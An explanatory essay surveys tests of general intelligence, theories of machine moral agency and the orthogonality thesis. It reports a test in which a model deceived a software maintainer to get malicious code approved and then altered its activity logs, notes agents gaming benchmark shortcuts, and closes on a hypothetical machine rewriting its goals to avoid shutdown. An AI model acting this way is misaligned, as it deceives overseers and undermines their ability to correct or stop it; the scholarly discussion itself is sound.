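Practical tests of efficiency use simpler quantities. Lassiter and Bent describe a score for machines that find their way around buildings. A failed attempt scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. The final score is the average over all attempts. For example, a machine that travels 20 metres to a kitchen 10 metres away by the shortest route scores 0.5 for that attempt.

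ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of a test that Chollet began, applies a similar idea to learning. It places the test-taker in unfamiliar environments that resemble small video games, without instructions. The test-taker has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve all the environments. The best score among AI models available at release was 0.50%, according to figures the foundation revised in April.

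A score on such a test also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions to the environment. For example, the same model might score 60% with a standard harness and 95% with one that does more to manage its *context*, the material the model can consult when choosing its next action.

The gap arises because the two scores belong to different agents that share a model. A policy gives an action for every history, but a model inside a harness responds only to the part of the history that the harness supplies. If one harness drops an early discovery about the rules and another keeps it, the same model will act differently in each. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, as long as they all get the same harness.

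The higher score matters more to someone who wants to know what the model could do when other people use it, because anyone with access might write better software for it. A rule that applied above 80% would exempt this model on one test and cover it on the other, and a developer could choose the software that kept its model below the threshold. A regulator can prevent this by testing the model both with the software that customers will use and with the best software available, and applying the rule if either score is above the threshold.

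Real evaluations have the same problem. Lassiter and Bent cite Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who found that evaluations of AI agents often fail to account for differences in the surrounding software and in the amount of text the agents process. Kapoor and colleagues also report that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores, and that evaluations seldom detect this. They responded with a common harness for nine benchmarks, a leaderboard with several measures and an automated check of the agents' logs.

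Even with an agreed harness, ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet defined. It tracks the actions an agent takes inside each environment, which is a rough measure of experience, but not how much relevant knowledge the model already had. Training a model on thousands of similar games would raise its score, but the added priors would lower its intelligence in Chollet's sense. A high score would therefore be good evidence that an agent can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience within a game, but weaker evidence about how efficiently the model acquired that ability.

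### A checklist of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) instead asks whether a machine has the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on many kinds of mental test vary together. The list has ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reading and writing, reasoning about new problems, working memory and speed. Each is worth 10% of the score, and 100% signifies AGI.

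Hendrycks and colleagues test the abilities separately because a system can often complete a broad task by using one strength to make up for a weakness, which conceals the missing ability. For example, a model that stores no lasting memories can appear to remember a customer if software gives it the transcript of every earlier conversation.

On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, with long-term memory storage as a major weakness. These results are from 2025 and do not describe the models of late 2026. The scores for individual abilities were more informative than the total. Two systems could both score 90%, one because it cannot store memories at all and the other because it is slightly weak at everything. The first could not learn from a correction it received last week, which matters a lot if its ethics depends on learning from corrections.

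Wang's objection to intelligence tests for machines also applies to the checklist. A vocabulary test is informative about a person partly because people with large vocabularies tend to have other abilities too, but a machine trained on the test's format may have only the vocabulary. Using many tests makes it harder to train for all of them, but it does not give machines the correlations between abilities that make the tests meaningful for people. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition is unnecessarily narrow because it ignores useful tasks that people can't do.

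The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that a single kind of intelligence could do everything. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, she observes that mental abilities can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She was discussing AGI in general, not the checklist, but her point suggests a possible problem with adding up abilities. If flexibility and planning conflict, a system might have to give up some of one to gain the other, and the total would not show which it had given up. Educated adults have a fair amount of both, however, so the conflict doesn't make the target impossible.

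In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, Hawkins (2025) argues that tests built from researchers' own intuitions about intelligence have a poor record in the history of AI. He would rather evaluate whether a system performs tasks robustly. His objection applies to ARC-AGI-3's invented games as much as to the checklist. Evidence of robust performance is useful for specifying ethics, because people need to know whether a machine will still respect a patient's wishes on a busy night. But tests of familiar tasks provide little evidence of how a machine will behave in unfamiliar situations, so they can't replace tests of learning.

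### Choosing what to measure

Every measure so far depends on someone's choice of tasks or weights. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that such choices are partly ethical, and that this is unavoidable and not a fault to hide. They apply the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on IQ research to *benchmarks*, the datasets and scoring rules researchers use to compare AI models.

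Their argument begins with the idea of a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded describes how they respond to evidence and also praises it. "Healthy" works the same way, and so does "intelligent" when it refers to a matter of degree. People disagree about which abilities belong to intelligence partly because they disagree about which abilities are worth having, so facts about performance alone can't settle the disagreement.

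The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he used statistics to estimate a hidden factor, *g*, that accounts for the overlap. Some researchers propose replacing the thick concept of intelligence with this technical one, since observation would then determine its boundaries. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers still disagree about how to divide up narrower abilities, such as memory, and whether *g* itself stays the same when the tests change. Statistics also cannot show why a factor deserves study or what institutions should do with it.

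Practical uses have shaped intelligence tests from the start. Binet and Simon designed the first one in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, so that schools could teach them separately. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses or shorter, less academic ones, so the choice of questions helped determine which education a child received.

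Checking whether a test is valid also involves values. One common check is whether results predict how people do in something more important than the test, but somebody has to decide what is important. A test that predicts income may not predict who will be a good neighbour. Validating AI benchmarks requires the same judgement. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, these benchmarks help to shape regulations, engineering goals and social norms. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that a popular benchmark can reinforce the kind of model that does well on it, which makes the original choice harder to reverse.

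Even universal intelligence, which seems to be the best candidate for a neutral measure because it includes every computable environment, has weights that depend on the reference machine. It also gives no priority to environments where people could get hurt. Goertzel's measure makes the choice of weights explicit as $\nu$ and $\gamma$. Chollet's full formula includes a weight for how much each task matters, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave speed the same weight as mathematics. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* goes furthest by proposing to quantify three values, joy, growth and choice, in terms of patterns that persist or develop over time. Few people would recognise a lasting pattern as joy, which suggests that a formula for a value may not capture it.

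Once people have chosen the games in ARC-AGI-3 and how to score them, a model's score does not depend on anyone's opinions or hopes. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li allow for this limited kind of neutrality, and ask benchmark designers to consider and document the values behind their choices.

A specification of machine ethics needs the same record. If it measures intelligence by success at economically valuable work, a machine's skill at manipulating lonely people counts only when somebody pays for it. The people writing the specification may be able to defend that choice, but they should make it openly, before the measure determines which machines their rules cover.

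## Deciding which machines count as moral agents

A measure of intelligence can determine which machines a specification covers, but not whether a machine can itself do right or wrong. If a clinic's scheduling program cancels a patient's operation by mistake, the clinic might blame the employee who set up the program, the company that sold it, or the program itself. Blaming the program makes sense only if it is a moral agent.

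Philosophers distinguish *moral agents*, which can act rightly or wrongly, from *moral patients*, which others can treat rightly or wrongly. A baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that a machine able to feel pain would have some moral status even if it had no higher mental abilities. People who specify how a machine should behave mainly need to know whether it is a moral agent.

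### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Discussions of moral agency usually start with the mind and ask whether a machine has intentions, feelings or free will. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid these questions by defining an agent through what an observer can record. An agent must have three properties:

- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
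- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something has these properties depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features that an observer chooses to record. Floridi's later chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, gives the example of three people discussing what is probably a car. A collector mentions that it has had only one owner, a mechanic mentions its replacement engine, and an economist mentions its running costs. All three descriptions can be accurate, although they share no features.

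The chapter applies the idea to Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a board position and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose each move. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. If it draws or wins, the operator adds beads for those moves. Eventually Menace stops losing.

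Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees a machine that interacts and makes its own moves but doesn't learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it is adaptive and therefore an agent. Someone who can also see the beads finds that one fixed rule, "draw from the box", explains every move. The apparent change of rules is only a change in the boxes' contents, so at this level Menace is not an agent.

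Floridi denies that this makes agency a matter of opinion, because some levels suit a purpose better than others. He considers a level that hides the code appropriate for most users of commercial software, since they cannot read it. Insisting on seeing everything could also make people fail the test along with Menace, because a scientist who could record every connection in a person's brain might find a fixed rule operating on changing contents there too.

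The designer, however, does see the code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, argues that a machine governed by a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent at the designer's level, and that the designer is fully responsible for it. A specification should therefore state the level at which it calls a machine an agent. Otherwise, a supplier could use the customer's limited view of a product to escape blame for something the supplier's engineers could see.

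### A thermostat, a spam filter and an AI agent

Floridi holds that an agent is a moral agent only if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. He imagines a camera that records two carers, H and W, in a hospital. Both take in information about a patient, make their own decisions and revise their methods from experience. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is a human and the other a machine, but a viewer can't tell from the recording which is which. Floridi concludes that such a viewer should count both as moral agents.

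An ordinary thermostat responds to temperature, but it doesn't change state by itself or revise its rules, so it is not an agent, even though a faulty one could harm patients in a cold ward. Floridi suggests that a future hospital thermostat able to regulate its own criteria would qualify.

A spam filter that learns its user's preferences counts as an agent at a level of description that includes the mail going in and coming out but not the algorithm. It is also a moral agent by this definition, because it could cause harm by discarding an email about a cancer test.

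OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions of an AI agent don't mention learning, which is one of Floridi and Sanders's requirements. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which emphasises that a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. But some current agents do keep a memory of earlier work. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes systems that store context across interactions, evaluate past decisions and refine their strategies.

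Suppose a clinic schedules appointments with an AI agent that has fixed weights and writes notes for itself in a file. The receptionist sees that it has stopped offering early appointments to patients who travel far, and concludes that it has learned. An engineer who can read the notes sees the same model responding to a longer input.

| | Thermostat | Learning spam filter | AI agent with notes |
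|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive, as the user sees it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive, as an engineer with full access sees it | No | No | No |
| Moral agent at the user's level | No | Yes | Yes |

The definition puts the spam filter and the AI agent in the same class, although the filter can lose an email and the agent can change a hospital's schedule for the week. It can identify machines whose conduct needs a standard, but it can't determine how demanding that standard should be.

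### A threshold for good conduct

Floridi and Sanders also define good and evil agents, using a *threshold* on the features the observer records. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it. This works best for software, where many of the features are numbers. For a heating controller, the threshold might be a ward temperature between 18 and 24 degrees.

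An inspector can check such a threshold without knowing the controller's motives. It also sets the worst-case standard that prohibitions on serious harm need. But the classification is crude, because a controller that lets the ward fall to 17.9 degrees once in ten years counts as evil, just like one that freezes the patients every night. The threshold also covers only what is recorded, so a controller could keep the ward warm by cutting off the heat to the operating theatre and still count as good. Whoever chooses the features and limits makes most of the ethical decisions.

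### Why generality changes what designers must verify

Floridi and Sanders's criteria overlap with definitions of general intelligence mainly in requiring learning. Their adaptability is close to what Wang means by adaptation, although he adds that the system must work with too little knowledge and time. But the criteria do not require breadth. Menace qualifies as an agent even though it plays only one game and its universal intelligence would be close to zero. An engine that used a fixed brute-force procedure to succeed in thousands of environments would have high universal intelligence, but it would not count as adaptive, even from its users' point of view. Rules that applied only to Floridi and Sanders's agents would therefore cover the spam filter but not this engine.

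To explain why breadth matters, Bostrom and Yudkowsky first consider programs that take over a single social task, such as recommending which mortgage applications a bank should approve. A program that never receives the applicants' race might still reject black applicants because of where they used to live. An auditor may be able to discover this if the program is transparent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want such programs to be predictable to the people they affect, much as courts follow precedent so that people can write contracts knowing how judges will treat them.

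A general machine may not be predictable in this way, even if its programmers do everything right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare these programmers to an engineer who doesn't know whether an aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises it will be very safe. They admit this sounds bad, but doubt that any other kind of guarantee is possible for a machine that solves unforeseen problems.

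The machine's designers would get that guarantee by verifying that it aims for solutions people would consider ethical, even though the designers can't know which solution it will find. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that engineers must treat ethical thinking itself as something to build.

They add that an assurance is trustworthy only if the method behind it would not declare an unsafe machine safe. Passing a behavioural test may not meet that standard. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. The model invented several identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A list of forbidden acts could easily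 have omitted some of these, and the altered record would have misled an inspector who relied on it.

The incident supports the case for checking a machine's aims, but it doesn't show that anyone can check them reliably. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but training sets a language model's weights, and no line of code specifies what the model will pursue. Even a machine with good aims can do harm if it predicts the consequences of its actions badly, so designers have to test its predictions as well.

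Floridi and Sanders's method can accommodate part of this argument. An observer may also record a machine's internal variables, and the threshold could then apply to the plans the machine considers as well as to its acts. The observer would need a way to read those plans accurately, which a record of outward behaviour does not provide.

### Whether a moral agent needs a mind

Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* uses a much stricter definition, in which an agent is a being with intentions and a moral agent is one that others can hold accountable for its behaviour. Under it, a dog is an agent but not a moral agent, and a tree that grows leaves is not an agent.

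Himma takes moral agency to require free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. Someone whom another person has drugged into uncontrollable rage has not chosen freely. Knowledge of right and wrong involves several abilities:

- understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible"
- grasping basic principles, such as the wrongness of intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it
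- recognising which facts make a rule relevant
- applying the rule correctly in clear cases

He argues that both requirements presuppose consciousness. Praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel something like pride or shame, so it makes no sense to hold an unconscious machine accountable, however sophisticated it is.

Floridi replies that intentions are hard to observe, even in people, and that an observer can identify the source of a harmful act without knowing the intentions behind it. Free will raises similar difficulties, and he considers it enough that a machine could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and that it could have chosen differently because it takes in information and adapts. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain that Floridi and Sanders separate *accountability* from *responsibility*. An agent is accountable for a morally significant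 act if it is the source of that act, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. Himma treats accountability and responsibility as the same thing, while Floridi and Sanders separate them and agree that a machine without mental states may not be responsible. Himma is right that punishing a machine that feels nothing would be pointless. But engineers can still correct or withdraw it, and to do that they need to know whether the fault lies in the machine or in its instructions.

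The specification writer can use both views. Engineers can test whether a machine recognises the relevant facts and applies a rule correctly in clear cases, without settling whether it is conscious. Passing these tests would not make the machine a moral agent in Himma's sense, so people would still have to answer for what it does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn that officials already use established procedures to avoid blame, and that an apparently impartial machine could give them a better excuse.

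### Whether there is a good reason to build one

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) criticise the reasons researchers give for building artificial moral agents. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, list six: that such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, are necessary for public trust, would prevent immoral use, would reason about morality better than people do, and would help people understand human morality.

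Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer the argument from inevitability by distinguishing between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a system that estimates whether an emergency caller is having a heart attack. The call is a matter of life and death, but a person makes the decision. Similarly, a therapy dog can do valuable work in a care home without moral reasoning. On this view, designers could make machines safe and leave the moral decisions to people.

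The replies differ because Poulsen and colleagues do not share a single position:

- Adam Poulsen wants care robots to adjust to each patient's values, but only within predetermined situations. He would not give this freedom to a surgical robot, because moral deliberation could interfere with the operation.
- Susan and Michael Anderson would keep people involved where the ethics is in dispute. They also want the blame for a machine's unethical conduct to fall on those who designed and built it.
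- Ben Byford points out that some decisions come too fast for people, such as those a self-driving car makes in traffic.
- Alan Winfield doubts the wisdom of using artificial moral agents in the real world, but thinks that building experimental ones could show what moral agency involves.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa replies that whether a machine takes on a moral role depends on the task. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, giving it to an autonomous machine also gives the machine the moral part. This weakens the distinction that Corti illustrates. Corti has only one job, so its designers could decide in advance to leave the decision to a person. The designers of a general machine can't assign all the moral roles beforehand because they don't know every task that its users will give it.

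Designers could still build a machine to refer certain decisions to people, as the Andersons suggest. But the machine would first have to recognise such decisions, which takes some moral competence. Referring a decision also takes time, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note that a choice not to act has a moral dimension too. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's criticism is most useful as a test for each product. The product's designers should explain why it needs to make moral decisions, and use ordinary safety engineering if it doesn't.

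### The argument from the halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that a machine which infers its moral principles from data cannot be a moral agent, because nobody can guarantee that it will always reach a decision. The argument relies on the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved that no single algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever.

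Passamonti first restates a moral problem as a question that a computer could process, namely whether action $x$ has moral property $P$. He then adds a condition from moral psychology, that $x$ must be consistent with the agent's earlier moral commitments. The machine must examine its own commitments to answer, and Passamonti argues that it cannot determine in advance whether it will find an answer or search indefinitely. He illustrates this with a military drone that might fail to decide between two actions. Since he considers reliable decision-making a condition of moral agency, he concludes that the machine is not a moral agent.

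The conclusion does not follow for an agent with a time limit. Let $M$ be the machine's moral reasoning program, $N$ the number of steps it may take, and $d$ a default action. The agent decides as follows:

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } M \text{ stops within } N \text{ steps} \\ d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This agent reaches a decision whatever $M$ does, because it only has to count the steps and doesn't need to predict whether $M$ will stop. For the drone, $d$ might be to hold fire.

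Even without a clock, the theorem would not rule out every moral reasoner. It shows that no single method can determine whether any given program will stop, but programmers can often prove that a particular program will. For example, a program that compares an action with a fixed list of commitments, with a limit on each comparison, will eventually stop. Passamonti's condition may also be too strict for people, since nobody can guarantee that a person facing a terrible choice will reach a decision.

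The time limit ensures a decision but not a good one. Passamonti cites Stenseke (2023), who argues that moral problems are intractable because they involve so many combinations of choices. If the machine often runs out of time for that reason, the default will determine much of its conduct. A specification should therefore state the default, justify it as carefully as any other rule, and require a record of how often the machine uses it.

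The halting problem makes inspection harder still. Suppose a machine performs a calculation and opens a gas valve if the calculation ever finishes. An inspector with a general method for telling whether any machine will ever open the valve could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A time limit and a fixed lifetime make the question answerable in principle, but the inspector may have to check a vast number of histories. Even the seedling machine, with two possible readings on each of thirty mornings, could receive more than a billion different sequences. Inspectors therefore need designs simple enough to prove things about, or some way to examine a machine's aims.

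### Profiles of agency

Recent work often treats agency as a matter of degree. Ranisch and Salloch describe Leonard Dung's "agency profile" (2025), which rates a system on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Since intentionality is only one of these dimensions, a machine could have some agency even if its intentions are in doubt.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose work Fourie summarises, use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They argue that different combinations call for different kinds of oversight. Their list includes generality, which Floridi and Sanders leave out, but has no separate entry for learning.

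A profile separates the machines that the three criteria grouped together. The spam filter works unattended, so it has considerable autonomy, but it can affect only one person's mail and has a single simple goal. The scheduling agent might have no more autonomy than the filter, yet it can affect hundreds of patients and must balance urgency, travel and staff hours. If the clinic also let it order drugs and answer legal letters, its generality would increase without any change to the model.

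The specification writer can attach a different requirement to each dimension. More efficacy could mean tighter limits on what the machine may do without approval, and more autonomy could mean closer monitoring. More generality would require the checks on aims that Bostrom and Yudkowsky recommend. Combining the dimensions into one score would prevent this, because a narrow machine that controls a power station could then score the same as a harmless assistant with many uses. The specification should also record separately whether the machine continues to learn.

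A profile describes how much agency a system has, while Fourie's typology classifies the type of agency. In it, agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He considers three conventional: individual humans as moral agents, individual humans as legal agents, and corporations as non-human collective legal agents. Three others are contested, including the moral agency of corporations. He calls the remaining two controversial: the moral and legal agency of individual non-humans, such as an animal or an AI system.

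The distinction between moral and legal agency matters because the law can treat something as an agent without establishing that it has a mind. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, even though philosophers still dispute whether it has intentions of its own or only those of its members. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the demanding conditions for moral agency. He argues that legal agency deserves separate consideration, especially when a machine adopts intermediate goals that nobody programmed and its actions are hard to attribute to a particular person.

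Fourie's typology can be used to classify a claim, but not to test whether it is true. It also does not follow that making a machine a legal agent would be wise. A machine with no property could not compensate anyone it harmed, and its maker might use its legal status to avoid paying. Fourie accepts that existing forms of agency may be enough when people can trace an action to a developer, an executive or a company. A specification can make tracing easier by naming, before the machine starts work, the person or company responsible for each kind of decision it makes.

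## Deciding whether general intelligence brings moral judgement with it

If a generally intelligent machine would work out ethics for itself, people could leave most of its ethics unspecified. Whether it would depends partly on the definition of intelligence. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the environment supplies the reward and the agent's score depends only on how much it collects, so a machine could get the highest score without ever making a moral judgement. A definition based on a well-educated adult comes closer to including ethics, since adults can follow a moral argument. Definitions that require a machine to form its own goals go further, because they make choosing goals part of intelligence.

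A definition of general intelligence covers only what a machine must be able to do. The specification writer also needs to know whether a machine that reached a moral conclusion would act on it, since a person can understand why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, at least in principle. A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else. Bostrom called his claim the *orthogonality thesis*, after the axes of a graph, where a point can combine any value on one axis with any value on the other. If he is right, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have making paperclips as its only final goal.

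In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't act on it. He defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal is simple enough to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. This claim is only about which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or that an agent will keep its goal as it becomes more intelligent.

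Armstrong starts with AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, which can be given any measurable goal because it pursues whatever reward signal it receives. To extend the argument to real machines, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like agent whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the agent's own goal. If that goal were to count grains of sand, the agent would use its unlimited computing power to find the most effective sand-counting machine that physics allows. Armstrong's argument only needs this machine to be physically possible, even though no one could build the agent that designs it.

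This step assumes part of what it is meant to establish. The designer would find the best possible sand counter, but if every highly intelligent machine gave up counting sand, the best sand counter would not be very intelligent. The thought experiment is more useful for showing how much a critic has to claim. The critic must hold that, for some goal, no designer, training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce a highly capable machine that pursues it. Even a human society with a strong motive and a million years would have to fail. That is hard to believe, especially of goals that intelligent people have already had. Armstrong's examples of gifted people range from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post.

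AIXI also pursues the reward signal itself, so an AIXI rewarded for counting sand might take control of the signal and stop counting. Strictly, AIXI therefore shows that great intelligence can go with any reward signal, which is slightly less than Armstrong wants to show but still gives little reason to hope for moral behaviour.

Armstrong's argument from *oracles* avoids this problem. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Armstrong imagines connecting one to a machine of roughly human ability that has its own goal. The machine asks the oracle what each option would lead to and takes the one that best serves its goal, so the two together act as a superintelligent agent with that goal.

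Suppose the gardening machine, whose goal is a moist reading, consulted an oracle. The oracle might predict that leaving the probe in a glass of water would produce thirty moist readings and kill every seedling. It could also explain fully why the grower would object. The machine would still put the probe in the glass, because only the readings affect its choice. Someone who rejects the thesis must claim that nobody could build such an oracle, or that nobody could connect it to such a machine. Yet any superintelligent planner must be able to predict the consequences of its options.

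The lesson Armstrong draws for designers is only that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals. A real team will use particular methods to aim at a narrow range of goals, and the thesis can't be used to predict how often the team will miss.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the thesis is true of one kind of intelligence, but deny that it supports the conclusion people usually draw from it. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

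1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI could bring about human extinction.

The first premise relies on *general intelligence*. Bostrom defines superintelligence as far exceeding human performance in virtually every domain of interest, so it is like human intelligence but greater. Müller and Cannon argue that such an agent could escape control because it can step back from its task and consider the wider situation. People use the same ability to reconsider their goals. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that an enjoyable game matters more than winning, and let the child win.

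The second premise relies on *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at finding means to a given goal. Bostrom explains the thesis in these terms, and AIXI fits the description exactly, since it cannot revise its reward.

An argument that uses a word in two senses is invalid, even if both premises are true. Müller and Cannon therefore test the argument with each sense in turn, using the same sense in both premises. If both refer to general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful, since humans sometimes revise their goals on ethical grounds and a more capable agent should be able to do the same.

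If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Existing Go programs play better than any human, but they have no information about anything beyond the board and are not dangerous. To become dangerous, a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of those thoughts could never think that winning by better play is more honourable, or that some things matter more than Go. They consider it arbitrary to allow the first set of thoughts and exclude the second.

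### Having a moral thought and acting on it

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could have all of these thoughts. A superintelligent machine can consider any proposition that people can, but it won't necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept a false proposition, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", and keeping a promise leads to the same number of wins as breaking it, the program is right to reject the claim that keeping the promise is better.

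That reply depends on an odd reading of "better", since the program could easily learn what people mean by the word. Häggström's other reply is stronger. Suppose "killing everyone is bad" means that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The program could accept that this is true and still carry out its plan, because its only goal is to win at Go. Müller and Cannon still have to explain why a true belief about ethics would change the program's goal.

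The same difficulty arises when a machine reflects on its own final goal. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally produce fewer, so the machine keeps its goal even though it has reflected competently.

Häggström allows that objective moral truths might alter this result, but only if they exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three were true, they would not guarantee human safety. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a machine might replace human beings with matter that experiences pleasure more efficiently.

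The charge of equivocation therefore does not refute the thesis, because an agent may be able to reconsider a goal and still never give it up. But Müller and Cannon are right that defining intelligence as skill at finding means to a goal is not enough to establish the thesis for general intelligence, and that it needs separate support, such as the oracle argument. Häggström's example also assumes a machine with one explicit and stable final goal, and he concedes that this makes his reasoning somewhat circular. A machine with many vague or conflicting aims might well change them on reflection.

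He also describes a middle possibility, in which machines that revise their goals eventually settle on one of a limited number of goals. Designers would then need to start a machine close enough to a good goal for it to settle there. They would have less to specify than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they would have to know which starting points were safe.

The dispute matters less for specifying machine ethics than for predictions of human extinction. Müller and Cannon themselves warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. A specification has to cover such machines whichever side is right about superintelligence.

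### Learning a final goal by reasoning about it

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) starts with the problem of vague goals. Even "maximise paperclips" does not specify whether staples count, or whether a clip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or there is no paper left for it to hold. Petersen argues that the designers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

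A machine can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it serves some further goal. A final goal serves no further goal. If the machine tested a final goal against another standard, that standard would seem to be the real final goal. Without a standard, any change to the final goal would be arbitrary. Petersen calls this *Hume's dilemma*, after David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot change goals by themselves.

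Petersen's solution is *coherence*, meaning that the machine looks for the version of its goal that fits best with its beliefs and other aims. Coherence can rule out some versions, such as one that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres, but Petersen thinks it is too formal to count as a goal itself.

A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future self. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, knowing that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan, she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital.

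Software can copy itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendants. Petersen extends the same reasoning back to the designers whose aims the machine carries on. They wanted paperclips for people to use, which gives the machine a reason not to turn everyone into paperclips. The designers' goals are not sharply separate from other people's either, so the machine tries to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen suggests that reconciling goals in this way is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

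The argument is convincing about vague goals but weaker about the designers. A machine could study their intentions to find out what "paperclip" means without adopting their concern for human life. Similarly, people understand that natural selection favoured those who left descendants, yet many use contraception. Being coherent wouldn't give the machine that concern either, as Petersen recognises when he cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering.

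Petersen also makes an exception for goals simple enough to program completely, such as maximising clips of one exact alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and few engineers would omit a safety feature on those odds. His argument is still useful to specification writers because it shows that a specification should state how the machine should settle questions that its goal leaves open, and whose intentions it should consult.

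### A machine that changes its own goal

Häggström's paperclip maximiser keeps its goal because switching would leave it with fewer paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines cases in which switching would produce more. Suppose programmers will probably turn off a machine that cares only about paperclips, so it can expect to make 100. If it also cared about the programmers' wishes, they would let it run, and it might expect to make 400. By its original standard, the machine does better to change its utility function. A promise to behave well would not be enough, because the programmers could see that the machine would have no reason to keep its promise once it no longer feared them.

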